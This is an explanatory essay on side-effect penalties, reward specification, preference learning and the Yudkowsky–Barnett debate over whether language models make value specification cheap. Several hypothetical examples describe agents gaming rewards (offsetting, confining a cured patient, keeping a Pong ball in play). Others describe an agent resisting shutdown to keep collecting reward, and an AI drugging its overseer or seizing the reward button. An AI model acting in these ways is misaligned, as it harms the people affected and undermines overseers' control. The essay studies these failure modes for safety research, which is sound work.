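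The usual fix is to simulate the future twice, once from the state after the action and once from the state after doing nothing, with the agent inactive from then on in both. If the agent drops a vase, the vase breaks in the first simulation but stays where it was in the second, so the agent is penalized for the difference as soon as it lets go. Lindner and colleagues object to assuming that the agent stops acting. A robot that jumps has a plan for landing, but the simulation leaves that plan out. They suggest simulating what the agent would actually do next.

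Even with the simulation, the stepwise baseline fails when the task requires an action with a harmful delayed effect. In a 2020 example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent must open the front door to go to the shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. A designer would want the agent to close the door behind it, but this is also a form of offsetting, since it undoes the agent's own earlier action.

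Suppose the agent earns 10 points for the shopping and loses 5 for a broken vase. With the stepwise baseline, it loses the 5 points when it opens the door, because the simulation predicts the broken vase, and it loses them whether or not it later closes the door. Once the door is open, the broken vase is the default outcome, and closing the door departs from it.

| Baseline | Leave the door open | Close the door |
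|---|---|---|
| Stepwise, counting losses only | 5 | 5 |
| Stepwise, counting gains and losses | 5 | 0 |
| Inaction since the start | 5 | 10 |

The table omits the small penalty for moving the door itself and subtracts the inaction penalty once, at the end. In the first row the agent has no reason to close the door, and in the second it has a reason to leave it open. With the inaction baseline, the agent closes the door because it compares the world with one where it never left home and the vase is still standing.

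The same thing can happen with a life at stake. A self-driving car has to reach the end of a straight road, passing a red light where a pedestrian is crossing. The car keeps its speed unless it brakes. When it first accelerates, the simulation has it hitting the pedestrian, and the agent receives the penalty immediately. At the light, hitting the pedestrian is already the default outcome, so driving on adds no penalty, and braking may even incur one.

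With the stepwise baseline, the agent saves the vase on the belt but leaves the front door open. With the other baseline, it closes the door but also puts the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues preferred the stepwise baseline in the 2019 version of their paper on relative reachability and recommended against it in 2020. Closing the door and putting the vase back both reverse something the agent did earlier, but the earlier actions had different purposes. The agent opened the door only to get out of the house, whereas it took the vase off the belt to keep it intact.

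A single action can also have both good and bad effects. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna discussed an agent that sets up a nuclear power plant that causes some pollution. The agent should clean up the pollution without cutting off the electricity, but both come from the same plant, and neither would exist if the agent had done nothing.

Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, suggest that timing might help, because reversing a recent change is often welcome, as with the door, while reversing an old one can do severe harm if people have made decisions that depend on it. They consider a compromise in which the agent plans for a limited period and compares the result with doing nothing over that period. It would then have a reason to close the door this morning but not to undo last year's cure. But the agent on the conveyor belt could still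 push the vase back, because it does so within a few steps, and any period long enough to be useful for the door would include them. Naiff and Goel acknowledge that the compromise still allows offsetting within the period and misses harm that comes after it.

### Paying for a task to stay done

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues proposed keeping the inaction baseline, allowing all offsetting, and relying on the task reward to protect the task's intended effects. The agent receives a reward at every step in which the vase is intact, instead of a single reward for moving it. If this reward is r and the side-effect penalty per step is p, keeping the vase for n steps yields (r − p)n, while putting it back after k steps yields (r − p)k. The agent keeps the vase whenever r is greater than p. It also still closes the front door, because the reward for shopping gives it no incentive to leave the door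 open.

They argue that this is a fair division of labour. Nobody can expect a task reward to cover everything the agent should leave alone, but it should specify what counts as success. The original reward in the vase grid was also flawed. Filan pointed out in the interview that an agent rewarded for each rescue would do best to keep pushing the vase off the belt and putting it back. Krakovna replied that the first version of the grid had this problem, and that she had fixed it by placing the vase, once back on the belt, ahead of the agent, where the agent could never catch it.

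Krakovna also described an alternative for tasks with a completion point. The agent uses the inaction baseline until it completes the task, and the baseline then restarts from the current state. The agent therefore has a reason to close the door before completion, but gains nothing by putting the rescued vase back afterward, because the rescue is now part of the baseline. She called this "a bit hacky" and said she had no good answer to the general problem.

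This alternative works best when rewards are sparse, meaning that the agent receives one only when it achieves something the designer wants for its own sake. Designers often add smaller rewards for steps along the way. If the shopping agent earned a point for opening the front door, the baseline would reset with the door open and the vase about to fall, and the agent would again have no reason to close the door. The designer also still needs the simulations at the moment of the reset, or the agent could set up some harm just before completing the task without being penalized.

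### What the remedy leaves out

In the vase example, the designer has to describe only one good consequence, but Lindner and colleagues are still right that most tasks have too many to reward. They raise three further objections to rewarding the solved state.

A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work may also be large enough to make it ignore harm that comes with finishing the task. In an invented version of the power plant example, the agent loses 5 points a day for the deviation caused by the electricity and everything people do with it. The daily reward for a running plant therefore has to be more than 5 points, or the agent will dismantle the plant. The agent can start the plant in two ways. The quick way causes a chemical spill, for which the agent loses 8 points once, and the careful way takes a day longer.

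| Daily reward for a running plant | Net gain per day of running | Cost of a day's delay | Penalty for the spill | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1 | – | – | dismantle the plant |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 8 | careful start |
| 20 | 15 | 15 | 8 | quick start and spill |

If the designer sets the reward high to make sure the plant survives, the result is a spill. The safe range for the reward is 5 to 13 points. To find that range, the designer has to know the total penalty for all the good consequences, which takes much the same knowledge as listing them.

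Another objection is that many tasks have no end state. A robot that keeps a hospital clean earns reward a little at a time and never finishes. Resetting the baseline at every reward doesn't help much. If a reward arrives at every step, this is the same as the stepwise baseline, under which the agent leaves doors open.

The last objection is that the remedy for offsetting, a reward for every day the plant runs, gives the agent a reason to prevent its own shutdown. The agent can collect this reward only while it is switched on. At 6 points a day, it gains 1 point a day after the penalty, so it would lose 1,000 points if switched off with 1,000 days to go. With a single reward, the agent would have nothing more to gain from staying on after finishing its task.

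Lindner and colleagues suggest a way to find the consequences without the designer having to list them. Given a causal graph (a diagram of what causes what), a program could look up everything that follows from the goal state. The agent would have to leave those things alone but could undo anything else. This gives the right answer for the vase, and also for the door, because having the shopping doesn't cause the door to be open. They suggest this only for tasks with a definite goal state, and someone would have to supply the graph or find a way for the agent to learn it.

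The proposal protects bad consequences as well as good ones. The power plant's pollution follows from running the plant just as the electricity does, so the agent would have to leave the pollution alone too. Arbital's *Low impact*, an article on AI alignment, makes this point about an agent that has to paint all cars pink. Exempting everything that follows from a finished paint job would allow people to notice that their cars are pink, but the agent could then also use paint made of tiny machines that keep copying themselves after the cars are done.

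The article suggests a way to separate the two cases without asking which one people would like. Perhaps the agent should exempt from the penalty only the consequences that most ways of doing the task would have. Almost any way of painting a car pink leads its owner to notice, while very few lead to self-copying machines. But the article also gives a counterexample, in which an agent that shuts down a nuclear plant should try to release no radioactivity at all, rather than the amount typical of a shutdown. If the line between acceptable and unacceptable consequences depends on human values after all, the penalty loses the simplicity that made it attractive.

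### Counting one patient's recovery

Filan doubted that a designer could specify all the good consequences of the tasks people would most like to give a very capable agent, such as finding a cure for cancer or inventing something like the internet. Krakovna agreed that this is "pretty difficult" and said the good effects can be hard to separate from side effects. Neither she nor Lindner and colleagues quantified the work, but a made-up example gives some idea of it.

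An agent cures one patient, who would otherwise have died. The recovery has three direct effects: the patient goes back to work, starts seeing friends again and frees a hospital bed. Each of these has three effects of its own. Because the patient is back at work, for example, a family has a second income, a colleague who had been covering can return to her own job, and an agency loses a contract for temporary staff. If every effect has three more, the number of new effects to list triples at each step.

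| Level | New consequences | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 9 | 12 |
| 3 | 27 | 39 |
| 4 | 81 | 120 |
| 5 | 243 | 363 |

Writing terms for all 363 consequences would cost $18,150 at the $50 per term assumed for the 10,000 harms. The total depends heavily on how many effects each consequence has. Five levels contain 62 consequences if each has two effects, and 1,364 if each has four. The choice of five levels is also arbitrary, because the patient's recovery keeps having effects for as long as there are people to experience them.

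The real list may be shorter. Different chains of consequences often lead to the same result, as when the second income and the time with friends both lead to a holiday. Distant effects also tend to be small, and an agent won't prevent an effect if doing so would lose it more reward than the penalty would. The designer can group consequences too. *Low impact* suggests that many tasks may have only a limited number of good effects to permit. Once the designer has allowed for patients feeling healthier and for more people being alive and using resources, the agent could minimise everything else. The article also suggests having the agent report its largest expected impacts to its operators, who would then have to judge only those.

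But the designer can't mark all 363 as good. The staffing agency's loss, for example, is bad for the agency, and the designer probably wants the agent neither to prevent it nor to seek it out. So the designer has to judge each entry and give it a weight. Grouping entries makes this harder, because a broad permission such as "more people using resources" covers some uses that nobody would permit individually.

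Omissions from a list of good consequences are also more dangerous than omissions from a list of harms. In the example with 10,000 harms, only 1% of the omitted effects raised the agent's reward, and the agent had to search for them. With the inaction baseline, the agent can increase its reward by preventing any omitted consequence that adds to the deviation, unless preventing it is too much trouble. *Low impact* describes an agent that cures cancer and then arranges other deaths to keep the world's annual death rate where it would have been without the cure.

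### One large reward for keeping the patient alive

A designer might reply that this listing is unnecessary because a very large daily reward for "patient alive" would outweigh the combined penalties for all 363 consequences, so the agent would never undo the cure. The vase experiments can't test this reply because a vase, unlike a cured patient, doesn't go on to live and cause further consequences, but the reply is easy to work through with invented figures.

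Suppose the agent earns M points for each day the patient is alive. It loses 1 point a day because the patient being alive is a deviation from the baseline. If the patient lives normally, the agent loses another 10 points a day for the patient's work, friends and everything else. If the agent keeps the patient in a quiet room with no visitors, it loses only 2 more points a day, for the room and the meals.

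| Daily reward M | Patient lives normally | Patient alive but confined | Patient dies | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −9 | −1 | 0 | let the patient die |
| 5 | −6 | 2 | 0 | confine the patient |
| 1,000 | 989 | 997 | 0 | confine the patient |
| 1,000,000 | 999,989 | 999,997 | 0 | confine the patient |

The large reward does protect the cure, because the agent no longer gains by letting the patient die once the reward, M, exceeds 3 points a day. But the agent earns the same M whether the patient lives normally or in confinement, so confinement stays ahead by 8 points a day however large M is. The reward therefore doesn't protect any consequence that the agent can suppress while keeping the patient alive.

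The designer could add a penalty for locking people up, which would have to exceed 8 points a day to make confinement unattractive. That would add another entry to the list of harms, and the agent would still have gentler options, such as advising the patient to rest or writing to the employer that the patient is not yet fit for work.

A better reply is to reward a broader outcome, such as a patient who is healthy and free to live as they choose. This one term could protect many of the 363 consequences, and it is how a person would describe a successful cure. But it leaves out consequences for other people, such as the next patient who needs the hospital bed. The designer would also need a test for whether someone is free, and an agent with a reason to reduce the patient's activity would look for cases that pass the test while the patient does very little.

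The stepwise baseline doesn't let the designer leave out the good consequences either. It removes the incentive to interfere with the patient after the cure, because by then the patient's normal life is the default. But if the agent simulates the future to catch delayed harm, it is penalized for the patient's whole predicted life when it chooses the treatment. Suppose a cure earns a single reward of 100, and the penalties of 11 for a normal life and 3 for a confined one now apply only once. A treatment that restores the patient completely scores 89, and one that clears the disease but leaves the patient in bed scores 97. The agent picks the second and has nothing to undo later. Without the simulation, the two treatments would receive roughly the same penalty, but the agent would have little reason to avoid a drug that destroys the patient's liver ten years later.

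## Can the missing preferences be learned instead of written?

Few designers would want to judge 363 consequences of one patient's recovery by hand. An agent might be able to infer many of these judgments from the reward functions people do write, the way they keep their homes, their answers to questions, and which of two results they prefer. Researchers have developed methods that use each of these sources.

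### The written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical engineer, Alice, who wants her robot to reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She writes a reward function and tests it on lawns and paths. Later the robot meets lava, which she never considered. If it takes her function literally, it may drive straight in.

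Their robot instead treats the function as evidence of what Alice wanted in the places she had in mind. There was no lava in those places, so she would have written the same function whether or not she minded lava, and the robot learns nothing from the missing term. For each set of weights w that Alice might truly hold, it calculates

P(w | written reward) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ) / Z(w).

Here φ is the feature totals, such as steps taken and squares of grass crossed, for the behaviour that the written reward produces in Alice's test environment, so w·φ is how good that behaviour would be if her true weights were w. P(w) is the probability the robot gave w beforehand, β is how skilled a designer the robot assumes Alice is, and Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over all the rewards she could have written.

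Suppose the robot can cross three squares of grass in the test environment or take a dirt path that is two steps longer, and it loses 1 point for each step. Alice could write a reward that leads the robot along either route, and she writes the one that leads it along the dirt path. If each square of grass is really worth −2 points to her, the dirt path is 4 points better, and with β at 1 she would write this reward 98% of the time. If she doesn't mind grass, the dirt path is 2 points worse and she would write this reward only 12% of the time. If the robot started with even odds, it should now be 89% sure that she minds grass. Neither route crosses lava, so the robot's beliefs about lava don't change.

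To plan, the robot samples possible weights, scores each square by the lowest reward any of them gives it, and takes the route with the best total. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on grid maps that were 5% lava. In the harder versions, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 numbers for each square that varied with the terrain. It avoided lava far better than the literal robot when Alice's reward applied directly to those numbers. It did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could label lava as a target and hide that the square was unfamiliar.

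Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the obvious objection that a robot judging everything new by its worst case will also avoid a giant pot of gold. The impact penalty had much the same fault, since it couldn't distinguish oxygen from poison. The researchers expect the robot will have to ask the designer about such cases.

The method also depends on how carefully Alice ran her tests. If her test room had a vase on the short route and she didn't notice it break, the robot would infer from her reward that she doesn't mind broken vases. That is a real risk, because many of the experts Booth and colleagues studied got even a toy reward function wrong. Alice must also supply features whose weighted sum can roughly match her true preferences. If the robot described terrain by its amounts of red, green and blue, probably no set of weights would express a dislike of lava. The researchers generated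 the written rewards themselves, so the experiments don't measure how many hours a human designer would save.

### The state of the world as evidence

Alice forgets to mention her vases because she has always walked around them. For Shah and colleagues, this makes the unbroken vase a clue. Their algorithm considers every past that could have led to the state s₀ in which the robot finds the room, and calculates how likely that state is if Alice's weights are θ:

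p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(s₋T) · Π π(aₜ | sₜ, θ) · P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ).

The sum runs over all pasts of T steps that end in s₀, and the product runs over the steps of each past. The term π is the probability that Alice takes an action, assuming she nearly always picks an action that is much better than the others but chooses almost at random between actions that are about equally good. The last term is the probability that the action leads to the next state in that past. The robot adopts the weights that make the present state most likely.

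For example, suppose Alice crosses the room once a day, with a 50% chance of breaking the vase each time if she doesn't care about it and a 1% chance if she does. The chance that it survives ten days is about 0.1% in the first case and 90% in the second, so finding it intact is strong evidence that she cares. A vase in a corner she never visits would survive whether or not she cared about it, so its survival isn't evidence of either.

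Shah and colleagues compared this method with the written reward alone and with two impact penalties, one for any change in the features and one based on relative reachability.

| Test | Written reward alone | Feature penalty | Relative reachability | Inferred from the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the way to the door | fails | works | works | works |
| Toy train that moves by itself | fails | fails | works | works |
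| Apples to harvest, no written reward | fails | fails | fails | works |
| Train that needs a new battery | fails | fails | fails | works |
| Vase far from Alice's usual route | fails | works | works | fails |

With the feature penalty, the robot broke the train at once to keep it from changing position. In the apple test, the robot saw two apples in a basket and inferred that Alice wanted more. In the battery test, it saw a running train and one battery missing, and inferred that she wanted the train to run. No penalty on change could have produced either inference, so the method covers part of the environment reward that the earlier methods could not.

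The last row is more worrying because robots will often go where people don't. Alice's route never passed the distant vase, so the robot gave it a weight of almost zero and walked through it. The failure disappeared when the robot no longer assumed it knew where Alice had started, since the vase would have been in her way from some starting points. This worked in a small grid where the robot could consider every starting point, but it would not help with harms that no human could have caused from any starting point. Shah and colleagues give the related example of oxygen in the atmosphere. People want it but did not put it there, so a robot looking for the results of human effort would not infer that they want it.

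The robot also has to know roughly how long Alice has been acting. If it assumes too short a time, it learns little. If it assumes too long, it still learns what to leave alone, but concludes that someone who picked only two apples in 100 steps can't have wanted them much.

In these tests, people wrote the features by hand, including one for the number of broken vases. They also gave the robot a complete model of how the world works, which it needed to tell whether Alice had caused something or it had just happened. They tuned the weight of the inferred reward relative to the written one, because Alice's inferred preferences mostly favour leaving things as they are. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the features and the world model with neural networks, and its algorithm could reproduce a simulated robot's skill from a single state.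 This removes much of the manual work, but copying a skill is an easier test than not damaging something when the task gives the robot a reason to.

### Asking which changes are allowed

A robot that can't infer a preference can ask about it, but a person would soon tire of answering for every object in a building. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, found a way to ask fewer questions. Their robot sorts the features of its surroundings into those it may change, those it may not, and those it doesn't know about. It treats the unknown ones as forbidden until someone permits a change.

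In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route would dirty a carpet, and the others involve boxes and doors. The robot first plans as if it could change everything, and finds it would cross the carpet. It then plans as if the carpet were forbidden, and finds it would move a box and open a door. It keeps forbidding combinations of the features it has found until no new ones turn up. Only the carpet, two boxes and one door could matter. The robot never asks about the third box or the outer door because the best plan doesn't touch them, whatever the answers to its other questions.

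In the example with 10,000 possible harms, most of the effort came from not knowing which 100 omissions the agent would exploit. An agent that searches its own plans can find those 100 and ask about only those.

Suppose the robot can ask the user only one question. It already has a safe route, but permission to cross the carpet would save it 6 points, and permission to open the door would save it 4. If it asks about the carpet, it loses at most 4 points compared with the better question, which happens when the carpet is forbidden and the door would have been allowed. If it asks about the door, it could lose 6, so it asks about the carpet. Zhang and colleagues call this the minimax-regret query, and in 1,500 trials with ten carpets their algorithm always found it. The advantage over simpler ways of choosing was largest when the robot could ask about only a few of many relevant carpets.

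Sometimes the robot starts without a route it knows is safe. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) let it ask the user about one feature at a time until it finds a safe route or knows that none exists. In one example, two routes cross a shared carpet, which the user allows with probability 0.5, and each route also crosses a carpet of its own, allowed with probability 0.6. A robot that first asks about a carpet most likely to be allowed needs 2.24 questions on average. If it first asks about the shared carpet, half the time the user forbids it, which rules out both routes, and the robot can stop. Otherwise it needs one or two more questions, 1.4 on average, so the overall average is 1 + 0.5 × 1.4 = 1.7.

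In random layouts with 10 to 14 carpets, their best methods needed about three questions or fewer on average, and with 40 carpets they needed fewer than ten. Saving human effort this way takes more computation, because the number of combinations to plan for can double with every relevant feature. Ten features give at most 1,024 combinations, while 40 give up to about a trillion, so the researchers stopped the search after five seconds on the larger maps. An incomplete search can lead to worse questions but not to unsafe actions, since the robot still changes only what it has permission to change.

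That guarantee covers only the features on the robot's list. Both papers assume that somebody has supplied the list, that the user understands every item on it, and that the user's answers are right. Zhang and colleagues mention a cat that escapes if the robot leaves a door open. A user who says that the robot may open the door might not have thought of the cat, and a robot with no feature for the cat's whereabouts won't ask about it. The user might also allow the door to be open only while the robot passes through. The robot can ask about that too, but each such condition adds to the number of possible questions.

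*Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) describes a robot that pushes a box over a rug because its model doesn't include the dirt this leaves. For the same reason, the robot can't ask about the dirt. The paper proposes that such a robot learn from users' feedback, or that people change its surroundings, for example by rolling up the rug.

### Learning from comparisons

The best-known form of feedback asks people which of two attempts is better. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and trained a neural network to predict their choices. The network, now usually called a reward model, gives each moment a reward r, and the predicted probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

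P(1 preferred) = exp(Σr₁) / (exp(Σr₁) + exp(Σr₂)).

If the rewards in the two clips add up to 3 and 1, for example, the model predicts that people will prefer the first clip 88% of the time. Training adjusts the rewards until the predictions fit people's choices. Meanwhile, the agent learns to maximise the current rewards and produces new clips for people to judge.

About 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match the benchmark's own reward on eight simulated robot tasks. A robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, without anyone having to define a backflip. Atari games were harder, with mixed results after 5,500 comparisons. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons took five hours and would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, or about 0.7 cents each.

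A $50 term looks expensive next to these prices, but as with trial and error, people can catch only harms that occur and that they can see. The original rewards for the robot tasks penalized large torques (twisting forces in the joints), and the researchers removed this penalty because a person watching a clip can't see torque. The table shows how much labour it would take for people to see a visible harm about ten times, assuming that it appears in clips at random and that they make 1,000 comparisons an hour, with two clips in each.

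| The harm appears in one clip out of | Comparisons | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 | 0.5 | $3.60 |
| 10,000 | 50,000 | 50 | $360 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000,000 | 5,000 | $36,000 |

The same comparisons also cover every harm that is at least as common, so the number needed per harm can still be low. And an agent that gains reward from a harm will soon cause it often, so people will find it easily if they are still watching. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected all their comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept the ball in play endlessly, because the reward model had learned only part of the goal from the early clips. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, calls this problem a reward-model generalization gap, meaning that a model may predict people's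 choices well on the behaviour it learned from but badly on behaviour that the agent finds later.

People can keep watching a simulated agent while it tries harmful things, but with a physical robot, somebody has to let it spill and break things. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) compared the rankings of three recent robot reward models with those of people who had watched the same attempts. The models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs of attempts when the robot only had to pick up an object and put it somewhere, but on just 52% to 62% when it had to use a tool, compared with 50% for guessing.

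A user gave one robot a written instruction to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The robot hit the bowl, and all three reward models still gave it high rewards. Another robot spilled nuts outside the plate while two of the models kept raising its reward. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the training videos, which mostly show successes. In the successful videos, the robot gets closer to its goal with every second, so a model can do well in training by rewarding progress and ignoring everything else.

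They then gave one of the models, which uses GPT-5, examples of failure. Written descriptions made little difference. Videos of real failures improved its agreement with people by about 8% on the simpler tasks, and adding a reward for each moment of the failed attempt improved it by about 10% on the hardest. The examples came from the same tasks as the tests, so the gain may be smaller on a task for which nobody has recorded failures. Recording failures takes robot time and can damage equipment, and many laboratories filter out the ones they do have. An alternative would be a model that estimates its own uncertainty, but Tian and colleagues reply that if a model has been shown only successes, there is no way to check how often it wrongly approves a failure.

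Software agents make failures easier to collect, but side effects remain hard to recognise. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) tested language models as judges of agents doing tasks on websites. When GPT-4o judged that an agent had succeeded, it was right about 70% of the time. When it reported a side effect, it was right less than 8% of the time, or about 12 false alarms for each correct report. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was right in 14% of its reports but missed more than half of the real side effects. The low figures may be partly due to side effects being rare, and both models are now well behind the best. Still, the same judges were far better at judging whether the task had succeeded, the same pattern Abrich found in hand-written checkers.

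Wrong labels can also affect cases beyond the ones they describe. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports on reward models trained on 1,000 pairs of answers in which the label always favoured harmful advice. On 799 test pairs, these models preferred the harmful answer more often than language models trained on the same 1,000 pairs did. In practice, nobody would label data this way on purpose, and the result doesn't show what a few careless labels would do. But learning from comparisons needs few labels because models generalise from a small number of examples, and they can generalise from mistaken labels too.

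### Assumptions about people

More data would not solve every problem with learning preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person using a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and includes the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that would produce that behaviour from that reward function.

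Alice's habit of walking around the vase, for example, fits all of these descriptions.

| What Alice wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| The vase whole | She takes the best action for her goal |
| The vase broken | She takes the worst action for her goal |
| Nothing in particular | She walks around the vase whatever her goal is |

No observation of Alice rules out the second description, even though it sounds absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer can already predict what she would do in any situation, so watching her for longer can't help. Asking her doesn't help either, because her answers are also behaviour that the same planner could produce.

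Scientists usually choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. That doesn't work here. The second description differs from the first only in two reversed signs, so it is about as simple. The third is probably simpler than any realistic account of Alice, because it needs only a record of what she does. A realistic account must also separate what she wants from what she gets wrong, down to details such as why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. (This last step is an argument and not a proof, and the length of a description depends on the language one uses.)

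An algorithm therefore has to start with an assumption about how people's actions relate to what they want, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. All the methods above make one. Inverse reward design assumes that Alice's reward worked well where she tested it, and Shah and colleagues assume that she mostly acts in her own interest. The robot with the carpets takes its user's answers as correct. Christiano and colleagues assume that people tend to choose the clip with more reward but answer at random 10% of the time.

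Such an assumption takes one line to write and applies to thousands of preferences, which is why learning can take so much less work than writing terms. But if the assumption is wrong, it is wrong for many preferences at once. If a forgetful person leaves medicine within a child's reach, a robot that expects people to arrange their homes sensibly will infer that the medicine belongs there. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), which treats many kinds of feedback as choices that reveal a reward function, describes a case that researchers have measured, in which people reward and punish a robot according to how well it does compared with what they expected. A robot that takes praise literally would therefore overrate a poor performance that was better than the last one.

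Designers can test for errors like these, but only in situations they think to try, and with people whose real preferences they know by some other means. Testing may not be very hard in ordinary situations, because people often agree about what someone wants and which of that person's actions are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Nobody has written these assumptions down in full, though a language model may have absorbed many of them from human writing.

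## Do language models that know ordinary norms still need the details spelled out?

If a language model has learned the assumptions people share, a designer might ask it to move a box and rely on its common sense to avoid breaking a vase. Long before such models existed, people argued about whether an instruction that short could ever be safe.

### The mother in the burning building

The best-known argument that it could not comes from *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. Yudkowsky imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which keeps resetting time until the outcome its user specified happens. The user's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The device doesn't take instructions in English, so the user gives it a photograph of her and asks for the greatest possible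 distance between her and the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air.

If the user forbids explosions, she falls out of a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Each patch rules out one disaster, as each extra term in a reward function does, and Yudkowsky sees no natural end to the patches. The user wants her alive, unhurt and not traumatised, and would like the family dog to survive too, but not if saving it meant she would die. Judging what the device does might require any of the user's values, and nobody can predict which. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." He adds that a full description of that morality would be long but finite.

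The Outcome Pump also has a regret button. The device treats a press as a terrible outcome, so this one term should cover everything the user forgot to mention. But the user can press the button only while alive, and in the story a burning beam kills him as he reaches for it.

Commenters on the essay have questioned whether the wish or the device is to blame. The device makes some futures more likely than others by resetting them less often. Suppose that without it, a fire crew has a 1 in 100 chance of carrying the mother 30 metres away, and an explosion has a one in a million chance of throwing her 100 metres. If the user asks only for her to be outside, the device is equally likely to keep either future, so the rescue remains 10,000 times as likely as the explosion. If each extra 10 metres makes the device ten times as likely to keep a future, it is 10 million times as likely to keep the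 explosion as the rescue, and the explosion becomes 1,000 times as likely overall.

Much of the danger therefore comes from asking for as much distance as possible. The milder wish isn't safe either, because she might be more likely to jump from a window than to meet a fire crew. But it would usually produce something that happens in ordinary fires, and a person could guess most of the bad cases in advance. The commenters disagree about whether a trained neural network would search for strange extremes as the device does.

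### Barnett's case that the wish has become cheap

Sixteen years later, people could describe the burning building to GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, and get sensible advice. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) took this as evidence that MIRI's researchers had overestimated the part of the problem they called value identification, which means producing a function that takes an outcome and returns how good it is.

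Barnett distinguishes this from understanding human values. A system could understand them perfectly and still lie about them or say nothing, which wouldn't help a designer. GPT-4 states its judgements in words that anyone can read and check, and he thought they were approaching the reliability of an average person's. A designer could therefore ask such a model whether an outcome is good and use its answers as the function. He considers an average person's judgement a fair standard because the 2007 essay was about judgements that the user's own brain already makes.

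He also cites a 2017 talk in which MIRI's Nate Soares discussed the enchanted broom in *Fantasia*, which floods a room because Mickey Mouse told it to fill a cauldron. Soares called this a fairly realistic picture of AI. Barnett did not expect near-future AI systems to fail dramatically at that task. He thinks the complexity of human values shows only that a machine has to learn them and that people shouldn't try to write them out by hand.

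In the example with 10,000 possible harms, writing a term against each one cost $500,000. If a language model can judge a plan for one cent, the same budget covers 50 million plans, and the designer doesn't have to know beforehand which harms to look for. This works only if the model recognises that a plan would cause harm. The language models in AgentRewardBench were poor at recognising side effects, though they were much weaker than today's best.

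### Knowing and caring

Yudkowsky replied to Barnett that he had never, since 1996, thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of. He thinks the hard part is making a system want those things. A system can represent human values accurately as facts about people and still pursue something else. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because it increases how much training must get right when shaping what the system wants.

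Another commenter explains the objection with an invented case about growing meat from cow cells. A biologist needs cells with about 500 particular gene variants. Somebody publishes a program that scores any genome for this purpose, so she can describe her target in one line as the genome with the highest score. But if she has no way to edit a genome, she is no closer to having the cells.

One critic points out that an instruction to phone a random stranger and ask what is good is also very short, yet nobody thinks it would make a powerful AI safe. A commenter on Barnett's side replies that the stranger would know nothing about the decision and would be far too slow to consult about every one, whereas a language model inside the agent has the whole context and works at the agent's speed. This is a good answer about the cost of specification, because a stranger could always have told a robot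 not to break vases, but no designer could have the robot consult one at every step. It doesn't answer the critic's worry about an agent that receives the advice and ignores it.

The complexity of values may matter less to that worry than either side suggests. One commenter on the 2007 essay notes that if a goal takes N bits to describe and training picks goals of that length at random, the chance of getting the right one is 1 in 2ᴺ. At 30 bits, that is about one in a billion, and even a crude goal that mentions humans takes far more than 30 bits because it has to define them. So developers who cannot steer which goal a system learns would almost certainly fail to give it even simple human values. Complexity may not stop developers who can, since they already train networks to compute very complicated functions.

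In May 2024, Yudkowsky added a note to the essay to say that it was about the complexity of what a designer has to get a superintelligence to value, and had never been about what a superintelligence could understand. Barnett replied that he had never claimed otherwise. He argued that a designer who has a reliable function for judging outcomes can point the machine at that function, which is much simpler than human values themselves.

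Yudkowsky answered that nobody knows how to make an AI pursue any chosen goal, and that any such function has to exist somewhere in the physical world. If the function is a person pressing a button, the AI may learn to drug the person or take over the button. Barnett expects the people supervising an AI to stay in control, because judging work is usually easier than doing it and they can use other software to help. Neither persuaded the other. Yudkowsky also rejected Barnett's division of the problem into specifying a goal and getting the machine to adopt it, because other people had introduced that division years after the essay.

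In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett goes further and treats GPT-4's good behaviour as evidence that alignment generalises well. He grants that the model might be faking its ethics and that smarter systems could still be hard to align, but he finds the simpler explanation more plausible. One commenter similarly argues that a designer doesn't need a genie that shares all its user's values, which the essay concluded was the only safe kind, because language models already respect common-sense limits when people make ordinary requests. Another commenter agrees that current models care about people's preferences in some sense but doubts that this would survive much stronger optimisation. This commenter would be more optimistic if developers could build models that, without extra filters, resist attempts to talk them out of their rules.

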